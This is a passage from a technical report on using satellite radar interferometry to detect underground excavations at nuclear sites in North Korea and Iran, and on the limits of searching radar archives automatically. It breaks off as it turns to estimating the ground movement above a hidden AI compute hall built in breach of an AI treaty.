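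Baek and colleagues found horizontal movement of up to 5.15 metres, compared with 3.5 metres in the earlier study, and attributed the difference to their sharper maps. They also mapped three areas of subsidence. The most severe, west of the explosion, sank by an average of 69 centimetres over 0.38 square kilometres. Other areas formed lines across the mountain, which they linked to collapsed tunnels.

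The link between the subsidence and the tunnels is doubtful. Baek and colleagues had no coordinates for the tunnels, so they placed the tunnels by hand from an image published by 38 North, and the lines of subsidence did not fall exactly on them. No known tunnel ran under the western area. Baek and colleagues suggest that an unknown underground facility failed there and caused the second seismic event, although Wang and colleagues had located that event to the south of the explosion.

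The volume is a bigger problem for the idea that collapsing tunnels caused the sinking. The western area alone lost about 258,000 cubic metres at the surface. A tunnel with a cross-section of 20 square metres would have had to collapse completely along nearly 13 kilometres to account for that loss. Some tunnels may well have collapsed, but unless there was an enormous hidden facility, most of the sinking must have had another cause. Pabian and Coblentz, in an extract that Suárez and Berrocal reproduce, observed that deformation was most pronounced in the top 200 metres of the mountain. They think the explosion threw the soft volcanic layers upward and the layers were compressed as they fell back.

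The dates of the images add another uncertainty. One of Baek's pairs ended on 12 September and the other on 28 September. Combining them assumes that the ground did not move much between those dates, but the mountain may still have been settling and aftershocks may have triggered more landslides.

### The site since 2017

After the sixth test, some Chinese seismologists suggested that the site was beyond repair. 38 North's *New Evidence that North Korea Could Still Conduct Nuclear Tests at Punggye-ri* (2018) disputed this using a map from the European Union Satellite Centre, made from ALOS-2 images of 29 August, 12 September and 26 September 2017. Mount Mantap was badly disturbed, but the map showed no similar damage in two other tunnel areas, 2.5 and 3.5 kilometres from the peak and accessible through the South and West Portals.

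North Korea invited foreign journalists to watch a demolition of the site in May 2018, but activity later resumed. *Signs of Activity Continue at Punggye-ri Tunnel 3* (Park, 2022) reports that in November 2022 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still saw signs of activity near Tunnel 3, behind the South Portal, but nothing unusual at Tunnel 4. In June 2024, IAEA head Rafael Grossi described the site as occupied and ready to support a new test, according to *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (UN News, 2024). The European Union still expressed concern about the site's readiness in November 2025, in a statement quoted by a forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

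The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite imagery and open sources, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (November 2026) reported. At a uranium plant in Yongbyon, the subject of the article, the agency could say only that the outside of an extension was complete.

### Digging without a bomb

None of these radar studies measured ground movement from digging the tunnels. Most compared images taken a few weeks apart, before and after an explosion, so they were unlikely to detect it.

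The European Union Satellite Centre's map comes closest to testing whether interferometry can detect tunnelling at the site, because its images may include the first weeks of digging at the West Portal. According to 38 North, substantial tunnelling began there shortly after the explosion. The map showed no disturbance in that area. But even a completed tunnel 4 metres wide and 200 metres down in good granite would lower the surface by only about 0.02 millimetres, according to the same elastic calculation that gave 0.18 millimetres for a 12-metre tunnel. That is far too little for an L-band interferogram to show, so tunnelling would not have changed the map.

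Analysts learned about the digging from ordinary satellite photographs. The heap of excavated rock outside the West Portal grew quickly, and an image from early 2018 showed about a dozen mining carts on it. The purpose of the work was harder to establish. 38 North's *The Challenge of Predicting Future North Korean Nuclear Tests* (2016) describes how excavation at the West Portal had made it difficult to tell construction from preparations for a test.

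Explosions move the surface much more than digging does because they make a cavity by pushing rock outward, while a crew carries the rock out through the entrance and leaves the rest of the mountain almost where it was. For an explosion that opens a cavity of 22,500 cubic metres, the size of the hall described in the Nevada section, 550 metres down in strong rock, the elastic formula gives about 18 millimetres of uplift on flat ground. If a crew dug the same cavity, the surrounding rock would close in by only about 44 cubic metres and the surface would sink by about 0.03 millimetres, ignoring the small rebound from removing the rock's weight. The 3.5 metres of movement in 2017 is about 20,000 times the settlement calculated for the 12-metre tunnel.

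Drainage is the only effect of digging that might have moved Mount Mantap by centimetres, as it did the ground above the Gotthard tunnels. Observers saw water flowing from a tunnel entrance after the 2017 test, but the explosion may have opened new paths for it. Analysts looking for a drainage trough would need several years of images from before and during the digging, and would have to separate any slow sinking from the after-effects of six nuclear tests.

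## Tunnel complexes at Natanz and Fordow

The closest public precedent for finding a hidden hall from ground movement is a 2022 study of a mountain in central Iran. Analysts working with Open Nuclear Network, a programme of the foundation One Earth Future, reported that the ground above the mountain's tunnel entrances started moving faster at about the time crews began digging. Unlike the radar studies of Punggye-ri, theirs covered several years before and during the excavation, with no nuclear explosions during that period.

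### The case for movement at Pickaxe Mountain

In July 2020 a fire broke out in a hall for assembling centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment complex. Saboteurs probably started it. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, then announced a replacement inside a granite mountain about 2 kilometres to the south, which Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. Rodgers, in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, counts five tunnel entrances, or portals: two on the east side, two on the west and one on the south.

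In *Usage of Synthetic Aperture Radar Data for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring*, Shin, Fowler and Pasquali (2022) processed 201 descending-pass and 192 ascending-pass Sentinel-1 images of the mountain, taken from 2014 to 2022. They used the small-baseline method, which suits bare, open ground. The maps showed subtle movement, which was strongest right above the tunnel entrances and sped up there between late 2020 and early 2021. Other analysts had already noticed new excavation there in late 2020.

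As with the Gotthard Base Tunnel, images taken before the digging help rule out the possibility that the slope was already creeping downhill. The two sets of images also come from different dates, so damp air is unlikely to have produced the same change in both. Shin and colleagues found no substantial movement at the Yongbyon reactor site in North Korea, so their processing doesn't produce a signal everywhere.

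But it is hard to judge how strong the Natanz signal was. In the text, Shin and colleagues give no rate in millimetres a year, no uncertainty and no control area, such as a similar slope with no digging. They also don't say whether the ground moved towards or away from the satellite. Shin's slides for a talk on the same work, *Leveraging SAR for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring*, don't include these details either.

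### How large the signal would have to be

If the 201 descending images are spread evenly from late 2014 to August 2022, about 42 of them date from after the start of 2021. With 5 millimetres of noise per image, the error in a rate measured over those 20 months is at best about 1.6 millimetres a year. For an analyst who requires a change of three times that error, the ground would have to move about 5 millimetres a year faster. Over 20 months, that adds up to 8 millimetres along the line of sight, or about 10 millimetres of sinking.

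False alarms are possible on a single mountain as well as across a city. Among 100 patches with independent errors, the largest error is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, or 4 millimetres a year. But noise is unlikely to produce a hotspot right above the tunnel entrances in both sets of images, so the movement is probably real, though its cause is much less certain.

Excavating a hall in good granite should lower the surface by much less than 10 millimetres. For an opening 20 metres across, the earlier elastic calculation gives about 0.5 millimetres of settlement, before subtracting the rebound from removing the rock's weight. The settlement could reach 10 millimetres if the rock were so badly broken that its stiffness was only 1 gigapascal. Drainage could also lower the ground, but it would tend to affect a broad area of the mountain rather than the entrances, and such a dry region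 may have little water above the tunnels to drain.

Shallow tunnelling near the portals is a more plausible source. The rock there is thinner and often weathered, so it could settle by several millimetres during excavation. In that case the radar would have measured the effect of tunnelling, but only near portals that were already visible in satellite photographs.

### Cut slopes and loose rock

The movement may have come from construction at the portals rather than from the tunnels' effect on the rock. To make a portal, crews cut into the hillside, level a platform and tip the excavated rock nearby. The cut slope can creep for months, and loose rock settles under its own weight. If a platform of loose rock 10 metres thick settles by 0.5% of its thickness in a year, its surface drops by 50 millimetres, which is 100 times the calculated settlement over the 20-metre hall.

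*Deformation of the Taleqan Dam, Iran, from InSAR and Ground Observation* describes a similar problem, in which movement of the loose stones and other cover material on the dam can look like settlement of the dam itself. The study compares radar measurements with ground surveys. TerraSAR-X measured up to about 20 millimetres of movement along the line of sight between May and August 2018. No public ground survey exists for checking the measurements at Pickaxe Mountain.

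A growing heap of excavated rock also makes the terrain model wrong partway through the series. The small-baseline software estimates only one height correction per point, which cannot fit the ground both before and after crews pile up the rock. The remaining error varies with the baseline, so it mostly adds scatter, but over a short period it could look like a trend.

Comparing the two viewing directions could help distinguish sinking ground from a sliding cut slope, which may appear to move away from the satellite on one pass and towards it on the other. Shin and colleagues had the images for this comparison but do not report the result in their text. A map of the ridge above the halls would also help, because the subsidence trough from the halls should be centred there.

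*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) divides the detection of undeclared nuclear facilities into two steps: finding evidence that a facility might exist, and resolving suspicions about it. Iran had already announced the Pickaxe Mountain project and analysts had found the portals, so even a clear result from the radar study could only have helped with the second step.

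### Dating the work from radar brightness

A later study of Pickaxe Mountain looks for disturbed ground, which avoids the problem of measuring small movements. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares the brightness of Sentinel-1 images over six years.

This kind of radar change detection works because flat, undisturbed desert reflects little of the radar pulse back to the satellite, while walls, buildings and vehicles reflect much more. Individual pixels are noisy, so analysts usually average many of them. Averaging 25 independent readings reduces the scatter from about 100% of the brightness to 20%, enough to notice that a patch of ground has become twice as bright. However, brightness doesn't identify what changed. A graded road may look brighter than the desert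 because of its rough edges and traffic, while smooth concrete can reflect the pulse away from the satellite and look dark.

CSIS therefore combined the radar data with optical images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite that can distinguish bare soil from other surfaces at a resolution of 10 metres. Together they showed three phases of work:

| Period | Changes in the images | Likely activity |
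|---|---|---|
| 2020 to April 2024 | Heavy change, including newly exposed soil | Excavation and road building |
| April 2024 to January 2026 | Less change, apart from a burst in late 2025 | Consolidation |
| From January 2026 | Stronger radar echoes along every road and near the portals, with less bare soil | Heavier use of the site, surfacing and probably construction inside |

Sharper commercial images from July and August 2026 supported this account. They showed new concrete on the roads and around the portals, and crews had flattened or removed some of the excavated rock. CSIS found no change at the Natanz plant, so weather or a satellite fault is unlikely to have caused the increase at the mountain. The text of the 2022 study includes no such comparison.

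The radar record tracked surface work well but was a poor measure of how much digging was happening underground. CSIS reports that excavation sped up between June and September 2025, during the quieter second phase. Road activity peaked in 2026, when excavation was apparently giving way to construction inside. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also describes steady construction over several years, with the tunnels nearing completion about five months after the June 2025 war. Once the roads and portals are in place, a crew can dig for a long time without changing the surface much.

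Work at a portal may not involve digging. Rodgers found that Iran had extended two of the portals between June and September 2025 and was covering them with gravel and sand. Annahar's *Iran buries tunnel entrances at Isfahan nuclear complex amid security concerns* (2026) reports that Iran covered tunnel entrances with soil at Isfahan, another nuclear site. Radar change detection would probably register the covering, and the loose soil might then settle by several centimetres. An analyst using only radar data could mistake a tunnel that Iran was closing for one it was digging.

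### What the spoil heap leaves open

Excavated rock, or spoil, gives a better idea of how much a crew has dug, but CSIS warns that it cannot show a facility's depth or layout. Some public estimates put the halls at Pickaxe Mountain 80 to 100 metres underground. CSIS says these estimates rely on the amount of spoil, which would be about the same whether the tunnels ran level, upwards or downwards. For example, a 400-metre tunnel with a 5% slope ends 20 metres higher or lower than a level one.

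The layout is just as uncertain. If a heap represents 100,000 cubic metres of solid rock, the crew could have dug 5 kilometres of tunnel with a cross-section of 20 square metres, or more than four halls of 22,500 cubic metres each. Broken rock also takes up more space than solid rock, and the analyst has to guess how much more. Iran is now removing some of the spoil, so new images would lead to an underestimate of its volume, and older ones are more useful.

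This evidence does not show what is inside the mountain. Israeli intelligence reportedly told the United States that Iran had moved centrifuges there in the autumn of 2025. CSIS could neither confirm this nor rule it out, although the continuing construction suggested that the site was not ready to enrich uranium.

### Fordow after the bombing

At Fordow, an enrichment plant inside another mountain, analysts used radar to look for the effects of bombing. On 22 June 2025 the United States dropped 12 GBU-57 bombs there, each weighing about 13.6 tonnes. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that the bombs left six craters, that two bombs were aimed at each point, and that the targets appear to have been ventilation shafts leading to the plant.

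Several radar analyses of the strike later circulated, but their quality was uneven. The GEOAI Team (2026), in *GEOAI February 2026 Newsletter*, wrote that several InSAR results appeared questionable or lacked "methodological clarity". The team, at Lebanon's National Center for Remote Sensing, had published a coherence analysis in July 2025 and then made its own InSAR assessment from Sentinel-1 data. The newsletter gives no displacement figures and does not name the analyses the team doubted, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

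A bombing is easier to detect than slow settlement because it disturbs the ground all at once. SERTIT, a satellite-mapping service at the University of Strasbourg, has a tool that looks for this in Sentinel-1 data. It needs at least three images from before an attack and one from after it. The main measure is a z-score, which compares the drop in coherence with its normal variation:

z = (usual coherence − coherence across the attack) / usual variation

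If coherence is normally 0.70 with a variation of 0.05, a fall to 0.35 scores 7, which is very unlikely to be noise. On a building site where coherence is normally only 0.40 and varies by 0.10, a fall to 0.30 scores 1. Construction can keep coherence low for months, while a bomb crater that nobody touches can become coherent again in pairs of images taken after the attack.

At Fordow, workers soon disturbed the craters. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, July 1, 2025* (2025) reports an excavator and a crane near the impact points on 28 and 29 June. By 1 July, workers had at least partly filled the three southern craters and covered one of the northern ones. A satellite that returns every 12 days on a given track had only an even chance of passing in the six days between the bombing and the arrival of the machinery. MCAC's *Iran Update*, from a Maryland state intelligence centre,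 adds that by mid-July soil covered all the craters, and there were new roads and flattened ground nearby. Radar pairs spanning these weeks show the combined effects of the bombing and the repair work.

The explosions themselves may have moved the surrounding surface very little. Each bomb carries about 2.3 tonnes of explosive and can reportedly reach a depth of 60 metres. Scaling down the cavity modelled for North Korea's January 2016 test gives a cavity of about 16 cubic metres for a pair of bombs at that depth, which would raise the ground by about a millimetre. The uplift could be several times larger because rock gives way more easily at shallow depth, but it would still be far less than the metres of movement at Punggye-ri in 2017.

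A hall could collapse without an obvious dip above it, so an undisturbed surface would not prove that the hall had survived. If the roof were 10 metres high and broken rock took up 30% more space than solid rock, rubble would fill the empty space once the collapse had climbed about 33 metres (10 / 0.3). Fordow's hall was reportedly at least 80 metres down, which would leave more than 40 metres of unbroken rock above the rubble. The ground might still sag later as the rubble settled, as happened after the JUNCTION test in Nevada.

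Ordinary satellite photographs had the same limitation. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the damage inside the halls "can't be determined with certainty", according to Good Morning America (2025). Decker Eveleth, a satellite-imagery specialist quoted by The New Arab, thought the centrifuge hall was too deep to assess from images.

### A new site in 2026

Iran has since started another large tunnel project, which analysts identified from satellite images of its roads, fences and portals. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reports that the site is near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres from both Pickaxe Mountain and the Isfahan nuclear complex. Visible construction began in December 2025, and a new road appeared the following month. An eastern tunnel had begun to take shape by April 2026, and a western one followed about two months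 later. By 24 November, the site had at least four active tunnel entrances.

The Institute for Science and International Security, which analysed the images, could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Cook that the site could instead be a missile base, because its location and entrances resemble those of other Iranian bases. The IAEA still had no access to Pickaxe Mountain. On 26 November President Trump said the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" there, although CSIS had found heavy road use earlier in the year.

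Cook reports no measurement of ground movement at Behjatabad. The Sentinel-1 archive should contain several years of images from before the first road, giving the quiet period that a radar study needs. But with 11 months of images taken every 12 days, and again assuming 5 millimetres of noise per image, the ideal rate error would be about 3.5 millimetres a year. Even then, an analyst could not yet be confident of detecting ground that was sinking by less than about 13 millimetres a year.

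## Searching radar archives for unknown excavations

At Pickaxe Mountain, analysts knew where to look because Iran had announced the project. To find an underground hall that nobody outside the state knew about, an analyst would have to search radar images of a whole region. Free archives and automatic processing now make such a search practical, but most of the ground movement it detected would have causes other than excavation.

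### What the archives contain

| Satellites | Images from | Band | Repeat interval | Resolution | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERS-1 and ERS-2 | 1991–2011 | C | 35 days | About 20 m | Free |
| Envisat | 2002–2012 | C | 35 days | About 20 m | Free |
| Sentinel-1 | 2014 onwards | C | 6 or 12 days | 5 by 20 m | Free |
| NISAR | 2025 onwards | L, with S in some areas | 12 days | 3–10 m | Free |
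| TerraSAR-X | 2007 onwards | X | 11 days | 1 m or finer at best | Mostly paid |

The European Space Agency (ESA) has put its ERS and Envisat archives online for anyone who registers. Miranda, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Sentinel-1 Mission Status*, count about 6 million processed images from these missions. The number of images varies widely from place to place. The Pomona study had 41 ERS images, and the Gafsa study had 17.

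Envisat stopped working in 2012, two years before the first Sentinel-1 satellite was launched. Sentinel-1 flies in a different orbit, so the phase of its images cannot be compared with the phase of Envisat's to measure movement between 2012 and 2014. If a crew dug a hall entirely within those two years, the free European archives could show only the slow settling afterwards.

Sentinel-1B failed in December 2021, and ESA ended Sentinel-1A's observations on 29 June 2026. Their replacements, Sentinel-1C and Sentinel-1D, are now both working and pass over the same ground six days apart, but ESA does not collect every possible image. According to *Sentinel-1 Mission*, a guide from the Alaska Satellite Facility, a pair of satellites covers Europe and some fast-moving areas every 6 days, and most other land every 12 days.

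The loss of Sentinel-1B left longer gaps in some places. ASF warns that parts of the world had little or no coverage from December 2021 until April 2025. Part of western Alaska, for example, had no image in the summer of 2022 until 15 August. Before relying on a record that shows no ground movement, an analyst has to check that the satellite was imaging the site during the suspected digging.

Radio interference can also spoil images. Miranda and colleagues report that new processing has reduced contamination from 20% to less than 1% since 2022. Persistent jamming still affects some places, and their map shows more of it in sensitive areas. A secret site near a military zone could therefore have a worse image record than open country nearby.

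NISAR, a joint American and Indian satellite launched on 30 July 2025, should make vegetated ground easier to search because its main radar uses the L-band. The radar has covered nearly all land since August 2025. ASF's *Available NISAR Data* reports that the first fully validated images became public on 6 November 2026. They date from 21 October 2026 onwards, and the mission plans to reprocess the older ones in 2027.

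NISAR's main weakness for this purpose is its short archive. If digging began before August 2025, NISAR has no images of the undisturbed ground. Analysts would need older L-band images from Japanese satellites, where these exist. NISAR also looks only to the left of its track and relies on Sentinel-1 to cover the Arctic, as Jayasri (2026) of India's space agency explains.

Commercial satellites provide much sharper images. Morley, Mather and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting shallow subsurface anomalies with airborne and spaceborne remote sensing*, list TerraSAR-X, COSMO-SkyMed and the ICEYE and Capella fleets among those that can resolve 1 metre or less. Umbra, an American company, sells similar images, and NASA announced evaluations of them in July in *Principal Investigator and Quality Assessment Reports Evaluate Umbra Synthetic Aperture Radar Data* (2026). But commercial operators take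 many of their images to order, so they may have no regular series of a remote mountain from before anyone suspected an excavation there.

### Ready-made maps of ground movement

Processing a region's images takes expertise and a great deal of computing, but some agencies publish the results. The European Union's environment agency, the EEA, manages the European Ground Motion Service, which publishes free maps made from Sentinel-1 data. The maps cover the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway and Iceland, but not Switzerland, where the Gotthard tunnels are.

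The service publishes its results in three forms. The Basic version gives movement along the line of sight, relative to a local reference. The Calibrated version ties these measurements to satellite positioning stations and had more than 15 billion points in the 2019–2023 release. The Ortho version gives vertical and east-west movement on a 100-metre grid. It is the easiest to use, and 47 of the 64 published studies that named a version used it. But a 100-metre cell would mix the 69-metre trough over a shallow tunnel with stable ground.

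New maps come out once a year, so the latest measurements are always 8 to 20 months old. The EEA lists releases for 2018–2022, 2019–2023 and 2020–2024. The producers move the five-year period forward instead of extending it because a longer series would lose many points.

With these five-year periods, the rate measured over a short excavation depends on when in the period the ground dropped. Suppose the ground drops 10 millimetres six months before the end of the period covered by one release and is otherwise still. A straight line fitted to that release gives a rate of 1.1 millimetres a year. In the next four annual releases, the same drop gives rates of 2.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 1.1, and later releases no longer include it. Steady natural sinking would give roughly the same rate every time. Comparing releases can therefore help to find a sudden drop, as can the displacement history that comes with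 each point.

The producers also discard points whose displacement histories have too large an error, which could remove some that dropped suddenly.

NASA's OPERA project publishes the frequently updated North American maps described earlier. Staniewicz and colleagues use Sentinel-1 images from July 2016 onwards. The maps cover the United States and its territories, Canada within 200 kilometres of the US border, and the mainland from Mexico to Panama. They have a value every 30 metres, but many values are averages over a much wider area.

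In snowy regions, OPERA leaves out winter images to avoid errors. If a crew digs a hall during the winter, all the settlement appears as one jump between autumn and spring. A large jump could exceed the limit for counting phase cycles.

NASA's *2026 OPERA Stakeholder Engagement Workshop* (2026) still listed a NISAR displacement product as upcoming in September. Neither service covers Iran or North Korea, although the European one has plans to expand worldwide in stages. For now, analysts studying those countries have to process the images themselves. NISAR makes this easier by supplying interferograms in which software has already counted the phase cycles, as *NISAR Urgent Response Products for Earthquakes* (2026) describes.

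### Thresholds, clusters and trend breaks

The simplest automatic search flags every point that moves faster than a fixed rate. *Deep Learning Framework for Detecting Ground Deformation in the Built Environment* (Anantrasirichai, Biggs and colleagues, 2020) cites a system in northern Italy that used a threshold of 10 millimetres a year. That threshold would miss most of the sinking that radar measured above the Gotthard Base Tunnel.

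Lowering the threshold lets in more noise. In the British data that Anantrasirichai and colleagues used, background velocities typically varied by 1.2 to 1.7 millimetres a year. The map had about 64 million points from one viewing direction. If their velocities were normally distributed with a scatter of 1.5 millimetres a year, about 27,000 would by chance appear to sink faster than 5 millimetres a year.

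Analysts can remove many of these errors by looking for clusters of moving points. They might require five neighbouring points to sink together, which is very unlikely to happen by chance if the points' errors are independent. It is much more likely if the points share an atmospheric error or sit on the same unstable building. The rule could also miss a small trough on a remote hillside, which may contain fewer than five usable points.

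Trend-break tests check for a change in a point's behaviour over time. Kuai, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic framework for infrastructure deformation anomaly warning using InSAR observations*, tested one on quay walls in Amsterdam. They grouped TerraSAR-X points along each wall and calculated the probability that each section had moved beyond an acceptable limit. They then used an algorithm called PELT to search for an abrupt rise in that probability.

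PELT divides a series into segments and chooses the division with the lowest score:

score = misfit within the segments + penalty × number of breaks

Software could look for digging by testing a point's displacement history for a sudden break. It accepts a break only if the break reduces the squared misfit by more than a set penalty. Without the penalty, it could always improve the fit by adding another break, even in pure noise. Suppose a point has 60 images, each with noise of 5 millimetres standard deviation, and drops 10 millimetres halfway through. Fitting the two halves separately reduces the squared misfit by about 60 times the noise variance. A common penalty for a series of this length is about 8 times the variance, so the software accepts the break. A 3-millimetre drop reduces the misfit by only about 5 times the variance, so the software would usually miss it.

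Kuai and colleagues report timely warnings for the quay walls and no warning in the case without a collapse. But the test covered only three sites, and the researchers already knew what had happened at each, so it cannot show how many false alarms the method would raise across a whole city.

### A neural network's search of Britain

A neural network can learn to recognise the shape of a settlement trough, but it needs thousands of examples. Britain had too few known cases, so Anantrasirichai and colleagues created artificial ones. They trained one model on round bowls like those over coal mines and another on long, narrow troughs like those over tunnels. The artificial tunnel troughs were 1 to 10 millimetres deep, and the team added realistic atmospheric errors and noise.

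The network needs a complete image, so the software first filled in the gaps between the unevenly scattered radar points. It then coloured the velocities in repeating bands as narrow as 1.75 millimetres a year, so that slight changes in velocity across the image appear as visible fringes. In tests on artificial data, the system found 97.9% of the moving areas and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the stable ones. Without the gap-filling step, its accuracy was only 54%, close to guessing.

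Even a false alarm rate of 2.1% is high for a national search. The network examines patches 2.24 kilometres across, and it would take about 49,000 of them to cover the United Kingdom without overlaps. If every patch were stable, the network would still flag about 1,000. The actual search used overlapping patches and averaged their results, so its number of false alarms would be different.

On the real map, which covered 2015 to 2019, the network found many known coalfields. The only tunnel it found in London was the Northern line extension from Battersea to Kennington, which the researchers had already chosen as a test case. It also flagged roads, probably because they had more measurement points than the surrounding fields, and a rocky Scottish shore that processing errors made appear to rise.

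Anantrasirichai and colleagues do not report recall for the real map, and nobody has the complete list of moving ground needed to calculate it. They warn that the network cannot detect very local movement, such as that from a sinkhole, because it looks too much like noise. The network could miss a narrow trough over a shallow hall for the same reason. It used only average velocities, and they suggest adding the displacement histories, where local changes are clearer.

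### The YOLOv11 mine detector

Coal mines are easier targets because they produce large, distinct subsidence bowls. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained YOLOv11, a general-purpose model for finding objects in pictures, to draw boxes around these bowls in single interferograms (*Automatic Detection of Mining Subsidence using InSAR and YOLOv11 Model*, 2025).

The team made about 120 interferograms from 50 Sentinel-1 images of Yangquan, a coal-mining area in China's Shanxi Province. They marked the bowls by hand, then rotated, resized, flipped and cropped the pictures to produce about 10,000 training samples. They used about 2,000 more for validation and 1,000 for testing.

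The best result was an F1 score of 0.83. This score combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with this score could have a recall of 95% with about 26% of its alarms false, or a recall of 75% with only about 7% false. Chen and colleagues don't give the two figures separately for their best score, so it isn't clear how many mines the detector missed.

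The detector would probably do worse outside Shanxi. The interferograms all came from the same area, so the same mine could appear in both the training and the test data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the detector elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues mention illegal mining as a reason to monitor subsidence but did not test whether the detector could identify it. Radar can show that the ground is sinking, but not whether the mining is licensed. An inspector would have to compare the subsidence bowls with maps of licensed workings and investigate any that fell outside them. Old workings or a legal mine's wide settlement trough could explain some of these.

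### What moving ground usually turns out to be

Such a search would also find many areas where the ground moved for ordinary reasons. In *An Incomplete Inventory of Suspected Human-Induced Surface Deformation in North America*, Semple, Pritchard and Lohman (2017) combined published results with more than 5,000 new interferograms from 1992 to 2015. They listed 263 areas where people had probably caused the ground to move, including 65 that were previously unreported.

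Groundwater pumping accounted for about half of the areas, mining for 21%, oil and gas production for 20%, and geothermal plants for 6%. Tunnelling was one of several causes that together made up the remaining 3%, or about eight areas. These shares count only the areas researchers found, and coverage was uneven, so they may understate how common small troughs over tunnels are.

The detection threshold also varied from place to place. In parts of Oklahoma and eastern Texas, Semple and colleagues could not reliably detect movement slower than 5 millimetres a year. They therefore questioned earlier claims that radar had measured slower movement caused by wastewater injection in eastern Texas. In another part of eastern Texas, they found uplift of more than 2 centimetres a year, probably caused by injection.

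### Why most alarms would be false

The chance that an alarm has found a secret hall depends heavily on how rare such halls are. If h is the share of patches that contain a hall, r is the recall and f is the share of other patches that the software flags, then:

chance of a hall after an alarm = r × h / [r × h + f × (1 − h)]

Suppose an analyst divides a mountainous region into 10,000 patches, two of which contain secret halls. Under the generous assumption that the software flags half of the halls and only 2% of the other patches, it would flag one hall and about 200 other patches, so each alarm would have about a 0.5% chance of being right. If the halls moved the surface so little that the software flagged only 5% of them, that chance would fall to about 0.05%.

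Better radar would not remove all of these false alarms, because many would come from real movement over wells, mines and landslides. Suppose that checking maps of known causes removes 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the halls. About 4% of the remaining alarms would then be halls. If satellite photographs showed a new road, portal or spoil heap at 90% of the remaining halls but only 5% of the remaining false alarms, about 45% of the sites with such signs would be halls. This assumes that the errors in each check are independent.

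The result is very different if analysts already suspect a particular site. If other evidence gives the site a 10% chance of containing a hall, a radar alarm would raise that chance to about 74%, assuming the same recall and a 2% false alarm rate.

But a false-alarm rate of 2% may be far too low for a construction site, because cut slopes and loose rock can move too. If 30% of similar sites without a hall also triggered an alarm, the chance that a site with an alarm had a hall would be only about 16%.

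### Telling the causes apart

The shape and timing of the movement can rule out some explanations:

| Cause | Usual shape | Usual timing | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater pumping | Broad bowl, often kilometres wide | Follows the pumping and may partly reverse | Wells and water levels |
| Longwall mining | Bowls hundreds of metres wide | Fast as the coalface passes, then slower | Mine plans and licences |
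| Landslide | Patch that moves down a slope | Often speeds up after rain or snowmelt | Slope and landslide maps |
| Loose fill or spoil | Limited to the heap or platform | Starts after tipping, then slows | Dated satellite photographs |
| Leaking tunnel | Wide trough, often along the tunnel | Can continue for years | Tunnel plans and water pressures |
| Supported hall in soft ground | Small trough above the hall | Drops during digging, then levels off | Building permits and photographs |

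These patterns overlap. An underground hall that groundwater leaks into can produce the same broad bowl of subsidence as a pumped well. If a state digs beside an existing mine, the mine can explain both the ground movement and the spoil heap.

Comparing the two viewing directions can help identify a landslide on an east- or west-facing slope, but is less useful on north- or south-facing slopes.

The absence of any record explaining a patch of moving ground is weak evidence of a secret excavation. In tests of the European service in France and Spain, only about half of the clusters of moving ground overlapped with inventoried landslides. In the Alpes-Maritimes, in south-eastern France, more than half of the possible landslides the service identified were missing from the national inventory. If official maps are that incomplete in France, an unexplained patch in a less studied country is more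 likely to come from an unmapped landslide or well than from a hidden underground hall.

Signs of work on the surface can narrow the list much faster. Morley and colleagues mention new tracks, spoil heaps, boring machines, vehicles and generators, and cite software that searches for spoil heaps. A search could start with these signs and then use InSAR to check whether the ground above the suspected excavation has moved.

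It is hard to judge from published successes how well searching radar archives would work for deep halls. Morley and colleagues reviewed 113 papers and found that the human-made targets were usually 1 to 10 metres deep and rarely deeper than 50 metres. Only 11% of the papers concerned defence or security, and governments may have found deeper tunnels without publishing their methods.

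## What a buried compute hall would leave in the record

An agreement to limit AI training would need a way to find undeclared data centres. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), large-scale AI development is detectable because it needs so much hardware, often concentrated in a few places. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of verification methods, estimates that satellites can usually find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, because large cooling equipment stands beside a fairly small building. One automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it.

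According to the review, outsiders cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s or their equivalent if a state is actively hiding its hardware. Sales records set a loose upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and by the review's estimate, further tracing will probably leave about a million unaccounted for.

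Proposals for finding underground sites are brief. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using geophysical methods to detect underground construction, but warn that these may not distinguish a data centre from other digging. *How to Catch a GPU* describes such sensing as "a confirmation tool, not a search tool", because instruments that pick up vibration or noise must be near the suspected site. Radar satellites can measure from orbit, but InSAR is also much better at checking a suspected site than at searching a region.

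*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) discusses a different approach, in which chips block work that breaks the rules. An undeclared hall of such chips would be of little use for a forbidden training run, but verifiers would still have to find older computing clusters, probably with satellite images and non-technical methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes underwater data centres as less likely than underground ones, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

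The estimate below of how far a buried compute hall would move the ground is original to this report. It combines the formulas from earlier sections with the dimensions of real caverns, and it has not been checked against measurements above a compute hall.

### The size of the hall

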